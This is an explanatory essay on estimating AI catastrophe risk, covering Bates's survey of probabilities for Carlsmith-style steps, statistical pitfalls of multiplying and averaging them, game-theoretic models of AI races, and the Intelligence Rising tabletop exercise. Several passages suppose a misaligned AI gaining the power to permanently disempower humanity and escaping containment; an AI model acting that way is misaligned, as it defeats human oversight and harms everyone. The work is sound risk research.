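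### A method from the search for aliens

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. Astronomers usually estimate how many there are with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attributed the puzzle to using a single estimate for each factor.

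Their simplest example has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies make up for the empty ones. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) gives a shorter version, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none should surprise nobody, since it happens half the time.

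Sandberg and colleagues then used real estimates, repeatedly picking a published value for each factor at random and multiplying the values together. The mean result was 53 million civilisations, the median was 100, and 30 percent of the results were below one.

### The survey

Bates needed a similar set of estimates for AI, and collected them in 2022 from 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked respondents to assume the invention of AGI (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities), dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that somebody causes on purpose. The answers below are percentages, each conditional on the steps above it.

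| Step | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2 | 91.1 |
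| Product of the six | 18.7 | 29.6 |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2 | 39.1 |

All of these figures except the product are geometric means of odds. The calculation converts each person's probability into odds (80 percent is 4 to 1), multiplies the odds of all *n* people, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

For the main result, a computer picked a person at random for each of the six questions, usually a different person each time, and multiplied their six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times. The mean of the products was 9.65 percent, the median was a little under 3 percent, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6 percent. About one product in twenty was 50 percent or more.

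### Why the averages come apart

The gap is easier to see in a smaller case. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent, independently of the others. That makes 64 equally likely combinations.

| Steps at 90 percent | Combinations | Risk in each | Share of all the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53.1 percent | 53.1 percent |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9 percent | 35.4 percent |
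| 4 | 15 | 0.66 percent | 9.8 percent |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | under 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |

The mean risk is 1.6 percent and the median is 0.07 percent. Seven of the 64 combinations, or 11 percent, account for 89 percent of the risk. A low value at one step cuts the total drastically and no later step can restore it, so high and low values don't cancel out. Bates gives the example of four steps at 60 percent followed by one at 10 percent, which brings the total to about 1 percent. It stays there even if the sixth step is certain.

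Writing 50 percent for every step and multiplying also gives the mean of 1.6 percent, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the steps vary independently. Swapping single probabilities for ranges therefore cannot lower the mean risk. After a reader of the essay pointed this out, Bates multiplied the simple averages of the survey answers and got 9.74 percent, almost exactly the mean of the simulation. So a lower mean explains none of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the fall comes from taking the geometric mean after multiplying the steps instead of before.

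### The mean is the number to bet on

A single decision, such as whether to pay for a precaution, should be based on the mean probability. Another reader showed this with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2 percent or 98 percent of the time, but nobody knows which. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent, so the bet earns $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only about 9 percent, which would lead you to turn the bet down.

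The survey results have the same problem. In 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35 percent. If these figures are actual probabilities, those worlds alone make catastrophe at least 2.7 percent likely, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6 percent.

The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns a whole galaxy. Averaging over the possible values of the factors gives the right chance for any one star, but the chance that all 100 billion stars are empty also depends on how widely those values vary. If the galaxy had a single star, using ranges would have changed nothing. The same is true of AI catastrophe, as Carlsmith defines it, because it is a single event.

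Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and did not want to argue about it. It is a respectable way to pool several people's forecasts, and it did better than a simple average in two large evaluations raised in the discussion. Those evaluations pooled forecasts that people had actually made, whereas most of the 5,000 products combine answers from people who might not recognise the result as anything they believe.

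### Do we live in a low-risk world?

Bates's main claim is about the spread, and it could hold without the 1.6 percent figure. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, but with only the experts' answers the share fell to between 35 and 40 percent, so by their estimates we probably don't live in a world with a risk that low. The low results also depend on a few people, since only ten of the 42 put any step below 10 percent. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

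The larger problem is that the spread describes people's opinions. Suppose one respondent thinks that something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives, while another thinks that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. Both will answer 50 percent. Only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds, and the survey couldn't record this because it collected single numbers. The analysis therefore has to use disagreement among the 42 respondents as a substitute for uncertainty about the world. Bates accepted that the headline figure describes what people interested in AI risk believe.

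It is unclear what counts as a low-risk world. Suppose an urn has a 10 percent chance of yielding a dangerous ball. You could truthfully describe it as two equally likely urns with risks of 9.9 and 10.1 percent, or as a 90 percent chance of an urn with almost no risk and a 10 percent chance of one that is nearly certain to yield a dangerous ball. The total risk is the same, but only the second description lets you say that we probably have a safe urn. Any risk below 50 percent can be made to sound reassuring in this way, because most events are nearly certain or nearly impossible once you know enough about the world. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is meaningful only if whoever makes it specifies which facts make a world low-risk.

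Bates's best reply supplies such a fact. In the example, the average house in a neighbourhood has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, so you would buy expensive insurance. You then learn that an incompetent electrician called Smith wired some of the houses, and that those have a 50 percent chance of fire while the rest have a 1 percent chance. Now you would do better to find out who wired your house, and either replace the wiring or stop worrying. The average is still 10 percent, but acting on it would be a mistake in either kind of house.

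This is a good argument for research, whichever world is more likely. In the small case above, someone who could identify the seven dangerous combinations could remove 89 percent of the risk by taking precautions in 11 percent of cases. Bates compared the safest and most dangerous simulated worlds and found that the incentives to build AGI were much the same in both. The most useful difference was in the chance that people could contain a misaligned system, and Bates urged funders to study that chance. But the comparison can only pick out steps on which the 42 respondents disagreed. If they all gave the same wrong answer to a question, it would look unimportant. Some disagreements may also be impossible to settle before the decision has to be made.

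### Shuffling people's answers

The sampling also ignores links between the steps, and Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to such links. The fragile-or-sturdy world in the discussion of Carlsmith's premises uses the same 10 and 90 percent probabilities as the small case here, but one hidden fact sets all six steps at once. The mean risk is 26.6 percent in that world, compared with 1.6 percent here.

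Nuclear engineers call one version of this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and analysts who ignore it underestimate the mean risk. Suppose a reactor has two valves of the same make, and valves of that make are equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 percent or 9 percent. An analyst who draws a separate rate for each valve will put the mean chance of both failing at 0.25 percent. But both valves have the same rate, so the correct figure is 0.41 percent. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on the subject, covers the analysis of such uncertainties in plant safety.

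One reader of Bates's essay imagined two forecasters estimating the same six steps. Aida puts every step at 10 percent, for an overall probability of one in a million, and Bjorn puts every step at 99 percent, for an overall probability of 94 percent. Someone who trusts them equally should say 47 percent. Picking one of their answers at random for each step brings the mean down to 2.6 percent, because nearly every draw mixes Aida's low estimates with Bjorn's high ones. This method leaves out the fact that if Bjorn is wrong about the first step, there is reason to trust him less on the next five.

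Bates replied that 0.4 percent, the geometric mean of their odds, was a better summary than 47 percent, because a simple average treats Aida's one in a million as about 1 percent. That is true, but raising her estimate to 1 percent would move the average by only half a percentage point. Aida's extra confidence makes very little difference to anyone who has to bet, as long as Bjorn might be right.

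Bates also looked for correlations among the survey answers and found more than chance would produce. They mostly involved the alignment question, and Bates judged them too weak to overturn the result. Merging some steps so that four remained made very low totals rarer and left the geometric mean about the same.

A more direct test is to multiply each person's own six answers without shuffling. When a reader proposed this, Bates found a mean of about 17.3 percent, against 9.65 percent with shuffling, so the independence assumption had lowered the mean risk by nearly half. Bates thought an error of that size was tolerable when the estimates were already uncertain by a factor of ten. That is fair if the aim is to show wide uncertainty, but less so if it is to show that the risk is lower than people thought.

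In the same test, the geometric mean of odds was 2.3 percent when each respondent's answers to the six steps were multiplied together, but 23.2 percent for the overall estimates they gave when asked directly. Some respondents' answers to the steps must have been far from their overall view. They may have failed to condition each step on the earlier ones, or their overall estimates may have been too high. If they failed to condition, even the 17.3 percent is too low, and correlations between different people's answers would not reveal the error.

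### Alignment and catastrophe in a race

In a second essay for the same contest, Bates complained that people in the field endlessly refine their probabilities but hardly ever argue about the structure of the model that combines them. Carlsmith's model doesn't account for change over time. Each step either happens or doesn't, and if alignment is hard at the start, it stays hard.

Bates replaced this with a model in which the outcome depends on which of three events happens first: a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule. This time Bates fixed the probabilities at their averages and drew only the dates at random from the survey. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The chance of a good outcome rose by less than that difference, because an unrelated disaster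 came first in some runs.

The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. If a model uses only those dates, the solution always comes a few years too late, but if it uses a range of dates, the solution sometimes comes first. Suppose that catastrophe is due in either 2045 or 2065, and a solution in either 2050 or 2070, with even chances. If the dates are independent, there is a one in four chance that the solution comes in 2050 and the catastrophe is not due until 2065, which means the catastrophe is prevented.

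But the dates may not be independent. If fast progress in AI brings both forward and slow progress delays both, the only possible pairs are 2045 with 2050 and 2065 with 2070, and the solution always comes too late. Drawing the dates separately repeats the weakness of the first essay. Some of the fall may also come from double counting. A respondent who gave AI a 57 percent chance of disempowering humanity may already have allowed for the chance that somebody solves alignment in time, in which case the race subtracts it again.

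The 6.7 percent estimate is no more trustworthy than the 9.8 percent one. Bates did not claim to have a better model overall than Carlsmith's, and admitted that treating alignment as a single event that removes all the risk was crude. The change in the estimate shows how much the result can depend on a choice that most readers would not notice.

### Timing, smaller disasters and warnings

A model that tracks time can represent policies that work by giving people more of it. Suppose that, once dangerous systems exist, each year brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 4 percent chance that someone solves alignment for good. The chance that catastrophe comes first is about 20 percent. If more research doubles the yearly chance of a solution to 8 percent, the risk falls to about 11 percent. In Bates's race, delaying the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. In Carlsmith's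 model, a delay changes the result only by pushing events past his deadline. A policy that postpones a catastrophe from 2065 to 2075 removes it from his total, even if nobody uses the extra ten years.

Both models also allow only two outcomes: existential catastrophe or none. An AI accident that kills a million people but leaves humanity in charge counts the same as a century without accidents. A policy that prevented many such accidents but didn't reduce the chance of humanity losing control would score zero. A single yes or no also hides the fact that a catastrophe could come from any of several systems. Bates pointed out that Carlsmith's model, as people use it, follows only the AI that comes closest to causing a catastrophe, and that containing one system does not mean containing the next. If ten systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of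 at least one would be about 40 percent. This omission makes the risk look too low, the opposite of the error from leaving out the race.

Smaller disasters also affect the larger risk, because people react to them. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of disempowering humanity if an earlier accident has frightened governments into preparing, and a 60 percent chance otherwise. If the chance of such a warning is 50 percent, the overall risk is 40 percent. If a law requiring companies to report accidents raises the chance of an effective warning to 75 percent, the overall risk should fall to 30 percent, but a model that contains only the 40 percent figure cannot account for the law. Bates did not know whether governments would respond to danger by speeding up alignment research or by slowing it down, and thought that both models handled the question badly.

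## Game-theoretic models of an AI race

In Bates's race between catastrophe and a solution to alignment, the dates are random and no one makes decisions. But a real company that thinks a rival is weeks behind will test its systems less patiently than one that thinks it has years. Game theory is the standard way to model such choices. A game lists the players, their options, and each player's payoff for every combination of options. A payoff is a number showing how much the player values that result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice, though every player may dislike the outcome.

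### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are short:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
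- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters a lot and cutting corners on safety gains a team little.

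In one case of the model, two teams compete with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Because the teams' positions are identical, they choose the same *s* in the equilibrium and each wins half the time.

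Now let one team consider lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. The cut also costs it ε/2, because in the half of races it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*)

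With μ = *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The paper's formula for *n* teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), gives the same safety level.

In the next case, both teams can see both capabilities, say 0.7 and 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, a gap the paper writes as Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Its payoff from staying behind is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/*e*, the most safety it can choose without losing. Here Δ/*e* is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

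Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so the leader's average safety is one third and the average chance of disaster is about 67 percent. This also matches the paper's formula, which is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no larger than *e*.

Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous because it lets a team work out what it would gain by cutting safety. Without that information, a small cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows how much safety it must give up to turn a certain loss into a certain win, and the leader knows this too. A leader with a big lead has less need to cut safety, but in three races out of four the lead is below 0.5, and the leader is then less careful than it would have been without the information.

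The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and in this example the risk is again 67 percent, so learning about the rival adds nothing to the damage. Weak teams cut safety the most to make up for their weakness, which squeezes all the scores into half the range. Any given cut then overtakes the rival twice as often, and even strong teams respond by cutting. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent, for other cases:

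| Case | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When there is less enmity, teams that know every team's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. They also thought secrecy about capabilities might sometimes help, but warned that it makes trust harder to build.

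### What the 50 percent depends on

Suppose a winner whose AI works must give the loser a quarter of the prize instead of keeping all of it. Losing now matters less, so two teams with no information about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk halves to 25 percent. If the loser's share is a third, both choose full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong's model to study a related idea, that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

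The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. It leaves out the possibility that customers pay more for a reliable product, or that a team works faster because it understands its own system. If each point of safety reduced speed by only half a point, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and the risk for teams with no information would be zero.

The risk rises if the losing team can also cause the disaster. In Armstrong's model only the winner can, but a team that is about to lose may already have tested something dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the risk depend on both teams' precautions. If the two count equally, the risk of disaster rises from 50 percent to 75 percent. A team that cuts its precautions still gains all the speed, but the cut adds only half as much danger to its own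 victory, so both teams cut further.

The disaster can happen only at the end of the race. No smaller accidents happen earlier to frighten the teams, and no team can pause to learn more.

Finally, the model doesn't let the teams bargain. With no information, each team's equilibrium payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and its AI then works half the time. If both could commit to full safety, each would get 0.5. The only obstacle is that each would gain by secretly cutting its own safety while the other kept the agreement.

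A safety pact is harder to reach when everyone can see who is ahead. If everyone takes full precautions, the leader is certain to win and a laggard with an enmity of 1 gets nothing by signing, so the leader has to offer something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. This deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

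### Luck, waiting and imitation

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also noticed something in Armstrong's rules that is easy to miss: the team with the highest score always wins. Research rarely works like that, since a weaker group may stumble on the answer. In their model, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

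With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 52 percent if *m* is 1. When *m* is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners on safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, and as *m* approaches zero both states choose full safety. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

Luck can also reverse the finding that secrecy makes a race safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6, but safer when *m* was lower. At those lower values, states that learned they were far apart in capability competed less hard, and states that were close had less to gain from recklessness.

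One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force, which could not see the real numbers, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The paper offers one episode for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private information. These episodes show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it because they were chosen to fit the combinations.

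In other models, the players act more than once, which changes the value of information again. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their results, a low risk keeps the firms racing forever, a high risk rules out racing, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold a slower pace. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to calculate how much safety to give up, whereas firms that keep responding to each other can also use it to check that nobody has sped up.

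In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), technical knowledge grows over time, and in each period a state can deploy a stronger or a safer version of the technology, or wait until it understands more. In Armstrong's public race, a narrower gap always means more danger, but in this model the effect depends on the level of enmity and the laggard's capability. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind, and the danger falls when it draws level. The paper compares this to a footrace, where runners at the back give up and those who are neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win.

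Safety research can also backfire when states have the option to wait. Suppose that a system has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both states consider it too dangerous to deploy. Researchers then reduce the chance to 20 percent, one state decides to accept that risk and deploys the system, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent. The danger would have been much smaller if the researchers had reduced the chance to 1 percent. This is a real possibility, but the model can't show whether any particular piece of AI safety research would increase the risk in this way.

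In evolutionary models of an AI race, developers copy strategies that have earned high payoffs rather than working out an equilibrium, and the modeller sees which strategies spread. In *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019), safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones skip the cost, move faster and risk a setback. Developers also share the income from products they sell during the race.

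The outcome depends mainly on how far off the final prize is. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 points and sales bring in 4 points a round. If the race lasts ten rounds, the prize averages 100 points a round, far more than sales, so unsafe developers take over. If it lasts a thousand rounds, the prize averages only one point a round, and developers who stay safe as long as their rivals do can compete. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) added a network of connections between developers and found less need for regulation when a few developers had far more connections than the rest.

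In the 2019 model, an unsafe developer's setback harms only that developer. This assumption fits a company whose product fails in public better than a catastrophe that kills everyone, although a later version gave similar results when setbacks hit the whole group.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken?

People who discuss the AI race in public often skip these details and call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and each prefers to hunt the stag as long as the other does too. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

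Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, worked out what separates the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, which they call a coordination game. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than a half. Accelerating also imposes a cost *c* on both countries, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone changes its payoff by:

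(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they are in a stag hunt.

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth 12 points before the cost. The table gives one country's payoffs for three different costs. The last column follows a suggestion by Abraham and her co-authors and relaxes the assumption that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one.

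| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma (cost 10) | Stag hunt (cost 15) | Chicken (cost 10 if one accelerates, 25 if both do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 72 | 67 | 72 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 48 | 43 | 48 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 | 45 |

The prize and the technology's difficulty are the same in every column, but the equilibria differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries accelerate, and a promise not to has no effect unless somebody enforces it. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. In chicken, if neither country randomises, one races and the other holds back in equilibrium, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never yield.

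*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar argument about whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither side builds it, both get zero. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if the AI is aligned and loses *D* if it is not, which happens with probability *q*. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the game is then a stag hunt. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt at any risk above 10 percent. The formula leaves out how much a country would hate losing the race, because that gives it a reason to build only if its rival builds.

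The post answers people who consider agreement hopeless, among them Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. In 2024 he wrote that any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" because either side could so easily break out of it. The arithmetic doesn't fully refute his claim. In the stag hunt column of the table, a country that holds back gains 3 points compared with accelerating if its rival also holds back, but loses 12 if the rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. With these numbers, the required confidence is 12 divided by the cost, so it is 40 percent at a cost of 30 but 99 percent at a cost of 12.1.

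Cooperation is therefore almost as hard in a stag hunt just past the boundary as in a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes easier only gradually as both sides take the danger more seriously. Inspections help in both games by letting countries trust each other in a stag hunt and punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats with no known end.

Cooperation also means different things in the two models. In the RAND report, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI and they choose only how carefully to do it, while in the forum post cooperation means not building it. Showing that one kind of restraint is stable therefore doesn't show that the other is.

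*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which might come from AGI), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. He finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

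The opening result follows from the choice of game, since mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The later steps are more informative. Repetition often makes cooperation easier because players can punish a cheat in the next round, but Root found that it made things worse, which is a reason not to rely on it. In his last step, as in the other two models, shared danger can make restraint worthwhile, though it may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which both sides go ahead, although each expects to lose by it, because waiting risks letting the other go first.

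### Can talk of a race start one?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival don't affect its choice. In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on how likely the country thinks its rival is to hold back. In the example above, a government that is 85 percent sure its rival will hold back should do the same, while one that is 75 percent sure should accelerate. A few alarming speeches could lower a government's confidence by that much, even if the rival's behavior hasn't changed.

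Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, raised this worry before most of these models existed. They argued that the language of a race carries risks of its own, separate from those of an actual race, because it can encourage developers to skimp on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to find other ways of describing the effort to build powerful AI. (Players in role-playing exercises tend to see AI as a race as well, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).)

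There is good evidence that people use the language of an AI race to get what they want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American officials and AI firms citing competition with China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces this language through lobbying campaigns, including one against a California bill that would have required safety tests. It also reports that China's main national plan for AI concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

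The evidence that such talk changes what the other side does is weaker. Transformer's best example is a complaint from a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai, who said that the American action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, and nobody has measured whether race talk made any laboratory go faster. The article also draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't an independent check on his worry.

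Formal models treat a race as given, which might seem to add to the problem. Abraham and her co-authors defend theirs as a neutral way for policymakers to separate the dangers of the technology from those that come from incentives. "Neutral" is too strong, because in their model somebody always builds AGI and the two countries are identical. The better defence is that these assumptions are written down. A senator who says America must win the race need not specify the prize, the chance of disaster or what China wants, but a modeller must. Because Armstrong's rules were explicit, Emery-Xu and his co-authors could see that they left out luck and add it. Explicit assumptions don't make the models good forecasts, and researchers have tested separately how well game theorists predict real conflicts.

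Transformer's evidence about China can be added to the RAND model. Suppose the cost stays at 10 and the American payoffs stay the same, but China cares much less about coming first, so its *A* is only 60. China would then gain only 4 points, before the cost, by accelerating alone, so it would rather hold back as long as the United States does. The United States still gains 2 points by accelerating. Once it does, the cost falls on both countries whatever China chooses, so China gains 4 points by accelerating too. Americans who had predicted that China would race would then see it do so. China would hold back only if joining in raised the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh those 4 points.

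## Intelligence Rising: 43 games and the changed views of those who ran them

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI. Its players decide what each side does, whereas in a formal race model the modeller fixes what each side wants and calculates what it will do. Players can bluff, panic or leave a clause out of a treaty. The people who run the exercise have published an account of how it changed their minds.

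The idea for Intelligence Rising came from Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In 2017 he joined a three-person role-play about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which "did not end well", according to CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*. He then spent two years running free-form versions with James Fox of Oxford and Ross Gruetzemacher, now at Wichita State University. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) say that the outcome of any action in those sessions depended heavily on the facilitator's worldview. They later added fixed teams, scores and a set path of technologies. The British charity *Technology Strategy Roleplay* now runs the game. It had an income of about £306,000 in the year to April 2025, according to its Charity Commission entry.

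### How a game runs

Players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play companies, one American (typically Alphabet, Google's parent, or Microsoft) and one Chinese (typically Tencent or Baidu). Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and a stock of AI talent. A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour, each representing two years.

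A round goes like this:

1. The teams negotiate, in the open or in private.
2. Each team picks two policy actions without knowing what the others have picked. An action can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a blockade or a recruitment drive. One of the two can be secret.
3. Each team assigns all its AI talent to research or to products, again openly or in secret.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once, using dice and judgement, and tells the players what has happened to the world.

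Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. A general language model, for example, gives a team more talent and lets it attempt automated propaganda, which adds to its soft power. A roll of 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, so a project that needed only one success had a 70 percent chance with three units.

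New technologies also create "concerns", such as unemployment or disinformation, which lower a shared score for global stability unless someone addresses them. The United States holds a presidential election every second round. The facilitator considers the state of the country, then rolls dice to decide the result. If the teams have signed a treaty on AI, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it is complying or cheating. Cheating is easier if the players put little work into verification.

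The top of the tree has two kinds of AI that the designers call radically transformative, meaning they would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals. The other is a broad collection of AI services. When a team deploys either, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly.

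*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce the game to players, describes two ways to win. A team can build a transformative AI safely, or it can hold a three-point lead over everyone else in one kind of power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone deploys an unsafe transformative AI.

Gruetzemacher and some of the players wrote up one online game in detail. The American team spent six years of game time building an agreement among all four teams to stop most research into more powerful AI and concentrate on safety. The companies that the facilitator controlled had not signed and continued their research. China had built up enough cyber power to be close to winning. To stop it, the American team let Alphabet break the agreement to research cyber weapons, but Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters,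 leaving it with one unit of talent, and Alphabet then rolled for AGI and failed. The American president retaliated against China with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber network survived because it had already spread around the world. China then deployed a safe AI and imposed communist rule everywhere.

### Three facilitators and their notes

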